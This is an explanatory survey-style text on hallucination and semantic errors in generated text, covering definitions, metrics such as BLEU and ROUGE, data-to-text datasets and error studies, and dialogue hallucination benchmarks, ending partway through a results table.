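# Hallucination and semantic errors in generated text, and the metrics that measure them

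## What counts as a hallucination, and how a metric for it is tested

Natural language generation is the field that builds programs to write text, such as match reports from tables of scores, conversational replies, translations and essays. Early programs filled in templates or followed hand-written rules, which kept the facts right but often made the prose stiff. The neural networks that replaced them write fluently, but they also produce statements that are false or that their input does not support. Researchers call these statements hallucinations.

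The term "hallucination" came from computer vision, where it was at first almost a compliment for programs that added plausible detail when sharpening a blurred photograph. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) trace that history and give what they consider the standard definition for text, content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Because hallucinated text reads well, a reader has to check it against the source to find the error.

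### One table, three sentences

The survey includes a basketball example, which in shortened form looks like this:

| Team | City | Wins | Losses | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | Houston | 18 | 5 | 108 |
| Nuggets | Denver | 10 | 13 | 96 |

Suppose a program has to describe the game from this table and writes:

- The Rockets beat the Nuggets 108–96.
- That takes Houston's record to 18–4.
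- Houston has won six of its last seven games.

The *source* is whatever the output has to agree with, in this case the table, and *faithfulness* is that agreement. The score is faithful because it matches the table. The 18–4 record is an *intrinsic hallucination* because it contradicts the five losses in the table. The claim about Houston's last seven games is an *extrinsic hallucination* because the table neither supports nor contradicts it. That claim may still be true, but checking it would require the season's results.

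*Omission* is the opposite error, in which the output lacks content it should include. A report that gave only Houston's 18–5 record would contain nothing false but leave out who won. Omissions, additions and wrong facts are all *semantic errors*, a class that covers any mismatch in meaning between output and source. A metric that counts only unsupported statements misses omissions, so it gives a perfect score to a system that writes almost nothing.

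*Factuality* is agreement with facts about the world, and it differs from faithfulness when the source is wrong or incomplete. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news item that calls a Taylor Swift album *1988 (Taylor's Version)* instead of *1989 (Taylor's Version)*. A summary that repeats the error is faithful to the article but false, and correcting the year without comment would make it true but unfaithful. A metric that compares summaries only with the article will score the one that repeats the error higher.

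### Sources and tolerance in four tasks

The source depends on the task. When a program describes structured data, the source is a table, a set of database records or a graph of facts. In dialogue it is the conversation so far, often with a passage of background knowledge that the reply should draw on. In machine translation it is the sentence to translate. When a user asks a chatbot for a short biography and attaches no documents, there is no source. The text can then be checked only against facts about the world, and hallucination means content that is false or that nobody can verify.

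Tolerance for invented content also depends on the task. Ji and colleagues rate it as very low for descriptions of data, where the output may be a summary of a patient's records, and as higher for dialogue, because a conversation partner should also be engaging. Tolerance also varies within dialogue. In one of their examples, a booking system receives a hotel's name and its moderate price range, and produces a sentence placing the hotel in San Diego. A traveller might book the hotel because of a location the system was never given. In small talk about tennis, an unprompted remark that Djokovic has been among the top ten players does no harm and keeps the conversation going.

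Added content is less acceptable in translation, because most people who use a translation cannot read the original and so would struggle to notice an addition. In free-form writing, whether invented content is acceptable depends on the genre. An invented village is fine in a short story but a serious fault in a travel guide.

*TRUE* (2022), a comparison of twelve metrics for detecting unfaithful text, does not count opinions and chit-chat as factual content, but the metrics do not reliably exclude them. Its error analysis includes 62 dialogue replies that at least one of the three best metrics misclassified, and personal remarks explained 10 of these cases. A typical one is "I've never heard of stamps", which needs no supporting passage and which no passage about stamp collecting could support.

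### Rival definitions, and a proposal to unify them

Researchers disagree on what counts as a hallucination. In translation, according to Ji and colleagues, most work reserves the term for output that is completely detached from the source sentence. For example, a Chinese sentence meaning that Mike goes to the bookstore on Thursday might be translated to say that Jerry does not go to the bookstore. Under the strict usage, this is a bad translation but hardly a hallucination, because it still mentions the bookstore. Other translation researchers have adopted the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, and they would call this an intrinsic one.

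Other papers define these terms differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) describes extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with training data or reality, so a true statement that is missing from the source need not count as one. It also says intrinsic hallucination can include the omission of crucial details. Researchers use "factual" inconsistently too. Some measure it against the world and others against the source document, which makes it mean the same as "faithful".

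Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, revising a proposal they first published in December 2025, argue that every existing definition rests on three choices that usually go unstated. A *reference world* $W$ fixes what is true. A *view* $V$ fixes how much of that world the model can see. A *conflict policy* $P$ fixes which source wins when sources disagree. The evaluator then splits an output $y$ into a set of small claims $C(y)$ and gives each claim $c$ a value, $T_{W,P}(x,c)$, which is true, false or unknown for the input $x$. The output hallucinates if at least one claim comes out false:

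$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \ \text{such that}\ T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

For the basketball report, $W$ is the table. The model receives all of it, and the table overrides anything the model has memorized about Houston's season. The 18–4 record is false. The claim about the last seven games is unknown, so it is not a hallucination under this definition. The older usage is broader and counts unsupported additions whether or not they are true. Liu and colleagues present their definition as one that covers earlier ones, but it covers these additions only if the evaluator adds a rule that whatever the table leaves out counts as false.

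Adopting the proposal would change benchmarks more than models. Benchmark designers would have to state $W$, $V$ and $P$ alongside their scores, so that readers could tell whether two hallucination rates measure the same thing. Some errors would no longer count as hallucinations. A web-browsing program that reports a Submit button that isn't on the page is hallucinating, but one that represents the page correctly and then clicks the wrong button has made a planning error. Where a computer can specify the whole world, as with a chess position, software can label each claim without a human annotator.

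Many researchers see hallucination as a calibration problem, in which models guess because their training rewards a guess over "I don't know". Liu and colleagues reply that a model that expresses uncertainty avoids the false claim but still fails the task if its representation of the world is incomplete. They also respond to the objection that each task already has working tools and needs no common definition, arguing that a shared structure explains why a remedy works in one setting and not another. For example, retrieving documents helps greatly when the relevant facts are in documents, but barely helps when they are the state of a running program.

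They concede that open questions come with no complete reference world, and that somebody has to decide how to split a text into claims and how to treat hedged ones. In practice, metrics often don't distinguish false claims from unsupported ones. The summarization metrics that Ji and colleagues surveyed combine intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations into one score because software has trouble telling them apart.

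### Counting matches: precision, recall, BLEU and ROUGE

The oldest automatic way to score generated text is to compare it with a *reference*, an example output that a person wrote. *Precision* is the share of the output that matches the reference. *Recall* is the share of the reference that turns up in the output. Their harmonic mean, F1, is high only when both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

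Metrics usually count *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced for translation in 2002, computes precision for runs of one to four words, takes the geometric mean of the four values, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. ROUGE, a family of summarization metrics, mainly measures recall. ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's two-word runs that appear in the output, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

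Let the reference be "Houston beat Denver 108 to 96", and score two candidate outputs against it:

| Output | Correct? | Word precision | Word recall | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston beat Denver 108 to 98 | No | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Denver lost to Houston 96 to 108 | Yes | 5/7 | 5/6 | 0.77 | 0 |

The false sentence scores higher on every measure except recall, where the two tie. It copies the reference except for one wrong number, while the true sentence shares no two-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU score is zero. (BLEU normally pools its counts over a whole test set, which avoids the zeros but not the underlying problem.) Ji and colleagues cite work that found hallucinated content in 25% of the summaries from systems that lead on scores of this kind. References may also contain facts that the source lacks, so a later metric, PARENT, compares the output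 with the table as well as the reference.

### Testing a metric against people

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human judgements. To measure *system-level* agreement, they have annotators rate outputs from several systems, average the ratings for each system, and compute the correlation between those averages and the metric's average scores for the same systems. Correlation ranges from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how close the relation between the two sets of averages is to a straight line, while Spearman and Kendall correlations depend only on how the systems are ranked.

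A high correlation across systems means that a metric can rank systems, but *TRUE* argues that it reveals little about single outputs. For example, a hypothetical metric might flag 60% of hallucinated outputs but also 40% of faithful ones. For a system that hallucinates at rate $h$, it flags a share of $0.6h + 0.4(1-h) = 0.4 + 0.2h$. Given enough outputs per system, the flag rates lie on a straight line against the true rates, so the correlation is 1. But using this metric to decide whether to show a user a particular answer would be little better than flipping a coin.

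*Instance-level* agreement concerns a metric's decisions on individual outputs. It can be measured by accuracy, the share of outputs that the metric classifies correctly, but accuracy is misleading when one class dominates. In SummEval, a collection of annotated news summaries that *TRUE* includes, 81.6% of the summaries are faithful, so a metric that labelled every summary faithful would be 81.6% accurate. Most metrics also return a number, so calculating accuracy requires choosing a threshold below which an output counts as hallucinated.

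The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve removes the need to choose a single threshold. It plots the true positive rate (the share of hallucinated outputs that the metric catches, also called recall) against the false positive rate (the share of faithful outputs that it wrongly flags) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated output gets a worse score than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect metric gives 1.

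*TRUE* reports areas under the ROC curve, multiplied by 100, and uses the source text as the reference. Averaged over nine data sets, BLEU scored 66.5 and ROUGE-L 69.2, against 81.5 for an entailment model, a neural network that estimates whether one text follows from another. The data sets cover summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrase but not tables or translation, so the gap may differ there. *TRUE* also rechecked some of the human labels and found errors in 10 of 100 random examples, and in 35 of 80 examples that the three best metrics had all appeared to misclassify.

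Even when a metric has a high area under the curve (AUC), the user still has to choose a threshold. *Schroedinger's Threshold: When the AUC doesn't predict Accuracy* (2024) examines this problem with data from *TRUE*, whose own results contain a small example. Q², a metric that generates questions and compares the answers, has a lower AUC than the entailment model (80.7 to 81.5) but higher accuracy (75.7% to 74.7%), even though the researchers tuned each threshold on the same examples they scored.

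How metrics rank can depend heavily on the test. *BUMP* (2022) pairs a faithful summary with a minimally different unfaithful one and counts how often a metric gives the unfaithful one the lower score. By this measure, Q² and the trained classifier FactCC ranked below even BLEU and ROUGE, but ranking the same metrics by area under the ROC curve produced a different order.

Ji and colleagues divide the metrics into statistical ones, which count matching words, and model-based ones, which use a neural network to extract facts, answer questions, test entailment or classify the text. Statistical metrics cannot recognize the same meaning in different words, and model-based ones introduce errors of their own. Qi and colleagues, whose survey runs to July 2025, sort 105 methods by what they rely on to detect hallucinations: outside evidence, the generating model's own consistency and uncertainty,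 or another large language model acting as judge.

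## Errors in text generated from structured data

Data-to-text generation turns structured data into prose. The input is often a table, but it may also be part of a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. For example, a system should turn the triple "Abilene Regional Airport | city served | Abilene, Texas" into a sentence such as "Abilene Regional Airport serves Abilene, Texas". Researchers have built such systems for weather forecasts, match reports, product descriptions and chart captions. The task suits the study of hallucination because the source is explicit, so an annotator can usually trace a statement to a particular cell or record, or establish that none supports it.

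### The main datasets

Systems traditionally learned the task from datasets that pair data with reference texts. Five of these datasets recur throughout the research. The sizes below come from *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the last of the five.

| Dataset | Input | Output | Origin of the references | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotoWire | Statistics of a basketball game | Game report | Sports journalism | 4,900 |
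| WikiBio | Biographical data from Wikipedia | Opening of a biography | Wikipedia | 583,000 |
| E2E | Attributes of a restaurant | Short description | Crowd workers | 50,600 |
| WebNLG | Triples from a knowledge graph | Short description | Annotators | 25,300 |
| ToTTo | Wikipedia table with some cells highlighted | One sentence | Wikipedia, revised by annotators | 120,000 |

RotoWire and WikiBio use existing text, which is natural and varied, but its writers were not working from the tables and had no reason to keep to them. For E2E and WebNLG, people wrote new text to fit the data, and this text tends to be plainer. As a compromise, ToTTo's annotators took real Wikipedia sentences and deleted whatever the table did not support.

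The datasets also differ in how much content selection they require. A WebNLG input contains exactly the facts to express, while a RotoWire system must choose which statistics to report from a large table. The median ToTTo table has 87 cells, and annotators highlighted a median of three.

### Kinds of error

| Error | What the data show | What the system writes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | The 1956 motorcycle Grand Prix season had six races | It had eight |
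| Wrong name | Michael Pillarella played Tommy in *Pizza Bagel* | Groff played Tommy |
| Wrong relation | An album reached no. 176 on the Billboard 200 and no. 5 on the gospel chart | It reached no. 5 on the Billboard 200 |
| Unsupported addition | The colours and display size of the Nokia 3310 | The phone comes from Finland |
| Omission | The same album's two chart positions | It reached no. 176 on the Billboard 200 |
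| Wrong inference | Houston beat Denver and has an 18–5 record | Houston has extended its winning streak |

Four of these errors come from models that Parikh and colleagues trained on ToTTo. The phone example comes from the annotation guide in Kasner and Dušek's *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (2024). The winning streak is an invented example based on the basketball table in the previous section.

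The categories overlap. A system has to count rows to get the number of Grand Prix races right, so the wrong number is also a failed inference. The model that wrote "eight" received only the highlighted cells and their headers, which may not have been enough to count from. Metrics that match words have trouble detecting the wrong relation, because "5" and "Billboard 200" both appear in the data and only the link between them is false.

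### How references teach a model to add facts

Much of the research attributes unsupported additions to the training data. For example, a dataset may pair a journalist's report of Houston's win over Denver with statistics from only that game. If the report also mentions that Houston has won six of its last seven games, it is a *divergent reference*, one that contains information missing from the source.

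During training, the model receives the data $x$ and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the words of the reference, $y_1, \dots, y_T$, more probable. It does so by minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, x)$$

The training loss counts every word of the reference, whether or not the table supports it. The table doesn't contain enough information to work out a team's winning streak, but the model can still lower its loss by learning how often reports mention streaks and which lengths are common. If 40% of reports on wins mention a streak, and nothing in the table predicts which ones do, the loss is lowest when the model gives a streak a probability of about 0.4 after any win. The model will then sometimes produce a streak of plausible length when it describes a new game.

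Divergent references are common. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) reports that 62% of the references in WikiBio are divergent, and introduces the metric PARENT to cope with them. When annotators building the ToTTo dataset deleted phrases that the table did not support, they changed 85.3% of the Wikipedia sentences and cut the average length from 26.6 to 15.9 tokens (words or parts of words).

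Reference texts written specifically for a dataset can also diverge from its data. E2E's creators checked instances by hand and found that about 40% left out or added information, although Parikh and colleagues list the dataset's references as clean. For example, the data list Cotto as a riverside coffee shop serving English food. One worker placed it in the city centre, and another mentioned neither the riverside nor the English food.

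### Cleaning the training data

If references cause errors, correcting them should make errors rarer. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) tested this on E2E in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*. They kept the human texts and used a script to change the data to match. The script searched each text for patterns that express an attribute, such as a price range, and rewrote the input accordingly. A manual check of 200 examples found that the script had made errors in 39.

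They then trained two neural systems, TGen and SC-LSTM, on the original and the cleaned data. TGen can use a reranker, a component that compares several candidate texts and picks the one whose content best matches the input. The measure was slot error rate, the number of added, missing and wrong attributes divided by the number of attributes in the input. On the original test set the rates were:

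| System | Original data | Fully cleaned | Only omissions corrected | Only additions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGen without reranker | 15.94% | 0.97% | 2.61% | 13.09% |
| TGen with reranker | 4.27% | 0.12% | 0.53% | 3.09% |
| SC-LSTM | 31.51% | 29.37% | – | – |

Cleaning the training data removed 94% of TGen's errors without the reranker and 97% with it. Cleaning helped more than reranking, since TGen made fewer errors when trained on clean data without the reranker than when trained on the original data with it. Despite the drop in errors, BLEU, which measures word overlap with the references, barely changed. With the reranker, it fell from 66.41 to 66.24.

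The result is good evidence that mismatched references cause errors, but weaker evidence that they cause hallucination, because nearly all of TGen's errors were omissions. Without the reranker, it left out 15.77% of attributes and added only 0.06%, so correcting the additions in the training data could prevent few errors. TGen seems to have learned from E2E to omit attributes, as the crowd workers had.

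The cleaned training set contained 8,362 distinct inputs instead of 4,862, so some of the gain might have come from more varied inputs. Dušek and colleagues think the accuracy of the training data mattered more, because the advantage persisted on a cleaned test set, where the reranked system's error rate fell from 4.05% to 0.87%. They left separating the two effects to later work. SC-LSTM hardly improved with cleaned data, which they attribute to its general difficulty with this dataset.

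Results on ToTTo show that faithful references are not enough to make a model's output faithful either. Parikh and colleagues had people judge 500 outputs from each of their two best models, both built on the pretrained language model BERT. An output counted as faithful only if the table or one of the references supported everything in it. The judges rated 76.2% and 73.6% of the models' outputs faithful, compared with 93.6% of human references judged the same way. For tables whose combination of headers had not appeared in training, the models' figures fell to 74.2% and 66.6%. The same models were not trained on the unrevised sentences, so the experiment cannot show how much revising them helped.

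Parikh and colleagues came close to creating divergence on purpose when they trained a model on ToTTo without page titles or other background information. About 82% of ToTTo's sentences draw on the title of the Wikipedia page, so this model's references often included people and events that were missing from its input. For the *Pizza Bagel* table, the model given the title correctly attributed the part to Pillarella, while the model without it attributed the part to "Harris".

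Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, each on a different dataset, and tested all three on five new kinds of data. The copy trained on KELM-Q1, which has automatically assembled references, made more errors than the copy trained on WebNLG on all five. On chart captions, it averaged 2.39 errors, compared with 0.43 for the WebNLG copy. However, KELM-Q1 is less than half the size of WebNLG, so noise in its references may not explain the whole gap.

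The copy trained on E2E made few errors but left out much more. Its coverage of important content in ice hockey reports scored 2.56 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3.99 for the WebNLG copy. Song and colleagues suggest that E2E's short texts and single subject encourage cautious output. Their version of E2E has 46,733 examples, the same number as the original training and development sets combined, so it probably still contained the omissions found in the uncleaned data. These may have contributed to the copy's low coverage.

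### Annotating errors by hand, 2020 to 2024

To find out how many errors systems really made, Thomson and Reiter had people mark them one by one. Their paper, *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020), covers basketball summaries by neural systems trained on RotoWire. Three crowd workers who knew the sport read each summary, looked up the facts and marked every mistake, and the final annotation followed the majority. They sorted mistakes into six categories:

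- **Number:** a wrong figure, such as 18–4 for 18–5.
- **Name:** the wrong player, team, place or day.
- **Word:** any other wrong word, such as "lost" for "won".
- **Context:** a phrase that misleads because of what surrounds it, for example by suggesting that a player belongs to the other team.
- **Not checkable:** a statement that the worker could not verify, or not in a reasonable time.
- **Other:** anything else, including nonsense.

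The summaries were each about 300 words long and contained roughly 20 errors, or about one per sentence, though the text was mostly fluent.

Kasner and Dušek adapted this method to large language models, which can describe data from a written instruction, without paired examples. Published test sets may be in the models' training data, so the researchers downloaded new data between November 2023 and January 2024. It covered weather, phones, ice hockey, health statistics and general facts from the knowledge graph Wikidata, with 100 test inputs for each. They gave three open 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-3.5 the same prompt, which included an instruction to add nothing to the data.

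A hundred crowd workers then marked errors in 20 outputs each. To help people agree more easily, Kasner and Dušek reduced the errors to four categories: incorrect, not checkable, misleading and other.

| Model | Outputs with at least one error | Errors per output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.6% | 3.18 |
| Mistral | 81.2% | 3.85 |
| Zephyr | 75.6% | 2.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.6% | 1.39 |

Contradicting the data was the most common error overall, but not for every subject. Descriptions of Wikidata entities averaged 0.11 contradictions and 1.01 uncheckable statements, so with short, simple inputs the models mainly added information. Weather forecasts, which had to condense long series of readings, averaged more than eight errors.

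The exact rates are uncertain. Most outputs had a single annotator, and when two people marked the same 100 outputs, their error counts per output correlated at only 0.53. The "other" category also includes style problems, and no category covers omissions.

Kasner and Dušek's preliminary tests suggest some causes of these errors. Models guessed a unit when the data gave a wind speed without one, and when the prompt included a sample output, they copied names from it into descriptions of unrelated data. Training on reference texts that diverge from their data cannot easily explain the errors, because Kasner and Dušek did not fine-tune the models on the data-to-text task.

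### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

In August 2026 Song and colleagues returned to Kasner and Dušek's test inputs with newer models. Besides prompting GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on WebNLG. They also trained a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on texts that the large one had written for similar inputs, a technique called distillation. No model learned from human-written text about the five test subjects. Another language model, GPT-5.1, marked the errors, and found at least one in these shares of outputs:

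| Text | GPT-4.1, prompted | Qwen3-32B, prompted | Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | Small model, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata descriptions | 11% | 33% | 8% | 10% |
| Ice hockey reports | 26% | 47% | 2% | 2% |
| Chart captions | 38% | 61% | 22% | 28% |
| Phone descriptions | 57% | 34% | 36% | 38% |
| Weather forecasts | 49% | 92% | 69% | 70% |

GPT-5.1 found errors in an average of 36% of GPT-4.1's outputs. On the same inputs, people had found errors in 60.6% of GPT-3.5's outputs, and GPT-4 had found them in 75.8%. The comparison is rough because the judges differ, but an improvement of this size is probably real. Individual figures are less reliable. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found errors in only 10% of the phone descriptions by the prompted Qwen3-32B, while GPT-5.1 had found them in 34%.

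GPT-4.1, the best prompted model, mostly made errors by adding information, averaging 0.14 contradictions per output and 0.47 statements that could not be confirmed from the data. Among its phone descriptions, 1% contained contradictions and 57% contained unconfirmed statements. Language models' training data probably includes a good deal about popular phones, so some of these additions may be true. They are still unfaithful to the source data, and a shop that wanted only its own product data on the page would have to remove them.

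Weather remains difficult because a system must match many similar numbers to the right times. Song and colleagues show a forecast, generated by their distilled model, that gives 17.19°C and heavy rain for 7 January. The input's four readings for that day are between 10.37°C and 16.6°C, all with overcast clouds and no rain.

These rates exclude omissions, which the judges were instructed to ignore. In a separate check, GPT-5.1 estimated how much of the important content each text covered. For the best large Qwen3 model in each subject, coverage was about 92% for Wikidata descriptions, 76% for phones and 46% for weather. A forecast has to leave out most of its input, so which content is important is partly a matter of opinion, and the two judges agreed less about it.

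Error rates are lower on simpler inputs. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (Warczyński, Lango and Dušek, 2025), specialists checked outputs for 75 WebNLG inputs without knowing which system had written each one. A prompted Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters stated unsupported facts in 7% of its outputs and left something out in 7%. BART, an older and much smaller model fine-tuned on WebNLG, stated unsupported facts in 33% and left something out in 19%, although its BLEU score was much higher (53.28 to 38.26). With 75 examples, 7% is about five outputs, and Llama 3 may have seen WebNLG in training.

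Warczyński and colleagues also had Llama 3 write a conventional program for the task, using rules and templates. Unsupported facts appeared in 13% of the program's outputs, partly because some rules contained mistakes, but a programmer could correct a faulty rule in about three minutes.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so its error rates probably overstate those of the best models in late 2026. *Finding Errors in LLM Outputs*, a Charles University slide deck that revisits Kasner and Dušek's task, also notes that newer models do better, but that results are worse in languages other than English.

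## Errors in dialogue

In a conversation, the information a reply must agree with changes at every turn, whereas a table stays the same while a program describes it. This information also depends on the kind of system. *Task-oriented* systems book hotels or look up account balances. They receive *slots*, named pieces of information such as a price range, and have to put them into words. *Knowledge-grounded* systems receive a passage of text along with the conversation and should base their replies on it. Open conversation has no slots or passage, so a reply can conflict only with what the speakers have already said or with facts about the world.

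| Setting | What the system has | Example error |
|---|---|---|
| Task-oriented | A hotel's name and its moderate price range | The reply places the hotel in San Diego |
| Knowledge-grounded | A passage on New York City's five boroughs | The reply gives New York State "over 46,000 large metropolitan areas" |
| Open conversation | A user's remark about being vegetarian | The reply asks how the user likes their steak |

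The hotel example comes from Ji and colleagues, a GPT-2 model wrote the reply about New York, and the steak is an invented case.

Slot errors are the easiest to label, because an annotator can check the slots one at a time, as with the restaurant descriptions in E2E. The other two settings are harder because people don't talk only to exchange facts. Suppose the passage says that time-travel stories often involve changing history, and the reply names a Harry Potter film as the speaker's favourite example. The reply contains nothing false, even though the passage doesn't support it. Whether a statement is true can also depend on the speaker. For example, "I love to surf" may be true of the person who wrote it but is false when a program trained on that person's words repeats it.

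### BEGIN's three labels

Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, dealt with such cases by adopting a strict rule. They trained four models on three collections of human conversations about supplied texts: Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG (which is about films) and TopicalChat. Their benchmark, BEGIN, contains about 12,000 of the models' replies. Three annotators compared each reply with its passage and chose one of three labels:

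- *Fully attributable:* the passage supports everything in the reply.
- *Not attributable:* the passage fails to support at least some of the information, even if that information is true.
- *Generic:* the reply is too vague to convey anything new, such as "I don't know about that".

The generic label keeps a metric from penalising politeness or an admission of ignorance as heavily as a misleading statement. In a pilot study, the researchers also tried to separate unsupported, contradictory and off-topic replies, but the boundaries proved too hard to define. For example, one model replied that Pokémon appeared on television in 1952, was created by Ringo Starr and directed by George Carlin, and had 100 episodes. The passage it was given mentions more than 750 episodes and, separately, names Starr and Carlin as narrators of *Thomas the Tank Engine*. The episode count contradicts the passage,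 the date is unsupported, and the credits attach real names to the wrong programme.

Annotators found 70.1% of the replies not attributable, 23.5% fully attributable and 6.4% generic.

### The human replies behind the models

The way people wrote the training conversations is part of the explanation. For *Wizard of Wikipedia*, one of the three collections, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) paired crowd workers. One played a curious apprentice. The other played the wizard, who saw Wikipedia passages before each turn and could pick a sentence to base the reply on. The researchers told wizards not to parrot the text and to present what they knew in a fun and engaging way. The resulting 22,311 conversations mix facts with personal feelings.

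Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, audited the same three collections. Two linguistics students labelled 200 human replies from each, and the researchers left out Wizard of Wikipedia turns for which the wizard had picked no sentence. Opinions, feelings and experiences counted as hallucinations unless they came from the passage. The students then labelled replies by models trained on each collection. These are the shares of replies that were wholly or partly hallucinated:

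| Replies written by | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Between 51% and 62% of the human hallucinations, depending on the collection, were personal disclosures such as opinions and experiences, so the high rates for people don't mean that they got most of their facts wrong. The students applied the rule consistently. Their Fleiss' kappa on Wizard of Wikipedia was 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Crowd workers who labelled another 4,000 replies from that collection found an even higher hallucination rate, 74.4%.

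GPT-2 clearly hallucinated more than the people whose conversations it had learned from. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.0% of GPT-2's replies were wholly hallucinated, compared with 19.7% of the replies people wrote. People usually mixed unsupported remarks with something from the passage. The evidence for the other models is weaker. Each percentage is based on 200 replies, so a gap of less than about nine points could be due to chance. Among these models, only DoHA showed a clear increase, and only on TopicalChat.

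CTRL uses markers that steer it towards objective statements close to the passage. On Wizard of Wikipedia it hallucinated much less than people did, but 42.0% of its replies were "uncooperative": the passage supported them, but they didn't suit the conversation. Most of these copied large chunks of the passage. People occasionally did something similar. One apprentice who couldn't find a job asked what the wizard did for a living, and received a definition of marketing. A metric that measured only agreement with the passage would give that reply a perfect score.

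Divergent references can explain why a model reproduces the rate of unsupported statements in its training data, but not why it exceeds that rate. Dziri and colleagues suggest several causes but did not test them. During training, a model predicts each word from a human's preceding words, but in use it predicts from its own, so one unsupported phrase can lead to another. Choosing words partly at random may also make a reply depart from the passage, as may patterns the model learned from internet text before it was trained on these conversations.

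### Rewriting the conversations

To find out how much improving the data would help, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) created *FaithDial*. Trained crowd workers rewrote part of Wizard of Wikipedia, replacing unsupported content with information from the passage, in their own words. If the passage didn't answer a question, the wizard had to say so and offer something relevant from it. In one conversation, somebody who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The original wizard says it "absolutely" loves to surf. The new one replies that a virtual bot can't surf, sympathizes about the sharks, and explains how surfers ride a wave towards the shore.

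The workers changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% in the original data. The researchers then trained T5, a general-purpose language model, on each version and had people judge 200 replies from each. The share of replies with hallucinations fell from 55.8% to 23.2%, even though the edited dataset was about a third the size of the original. The judges also found the faithful replies of the model trained on the edited data more cooperative and engaging.

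This result adds to the E2E experiments, in which cleaner references mainly fixed omissions. Here most of the errors were additions, and correcting the references more than halved them. The hallucination rate also fell, from 48.0% to 24.2%, when the researchers tested both models on the original Wizard of Wikipedia. But the model trained on the edited replies still hallucinated in 23% of its own, while only about 6% of the edited replies contained hallucinations. A classifier that the researchers trained on the edits flagged just 4.3% of the model's replies, so it missed most of the hallucinations.

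When tested on TopicalChat, a model trained on FaithDial hallucinated in 41.0% of its replies, compared with 71.4% for one trained on TopicalChat itself. However, the judges found the FaithDial model less engaging (2.20 on a scale of 1 to 4, compared with 2.56). FaithDial's rules don't allow the bot to express its own opinions or mention true facts that aren't in the passage it is given, so they suit a reference service better than a companion.

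A system can also refuse to answer when it has the information it needs. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about Korean financial documents, includes a test in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote their own replies. False refusals made up 186 of GPT-4o's 214 errors, while 44 of Gemini's 68 errors were answers to questions it should have declined. The benchmark counts both kinds of error as hallucinations. A refusal that wrongly denies that the documents contain the answer makes a false statement, but one that merely declines to answer is closer to an omission.

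### How errors carry over between turns

A model generates its reply at turn $n$ from the conversation so far and the passage $K$, if there is one:

$$u_n \sim p_\theta(u \mid u_1, \dots, u_{n-1}, K)$$

The earlier turns $u_1, \dots, u_{n-1}$ include the model's own replies, so an error in one reply becomes part of the input to every later one. It may also become part of the source. A metric that checks replies only against the conversation history will count a repetition of the error as faithful.

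*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) measures errors over three turns of open conversation. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. Except in coding, each question includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text, which the judge can then check.

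The judge is an automatic system built around GPT-5-mini. It extracts individual claims with their citations, then searches the web for each one, in up to five rounds, until it has enough evidence. It reads web pages and PDFs in full where necessary, whereas earlier tools relied on short search-engine extracts. It then checks whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. For example, one reply correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but said the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

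Coding replies rarely cite anything, so the judge assesses each reply as a whole and marks it as hallucinated if it installs, imports or calls software that doesn't exist. To save money, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the other subjects and checked at most five claims per reply.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
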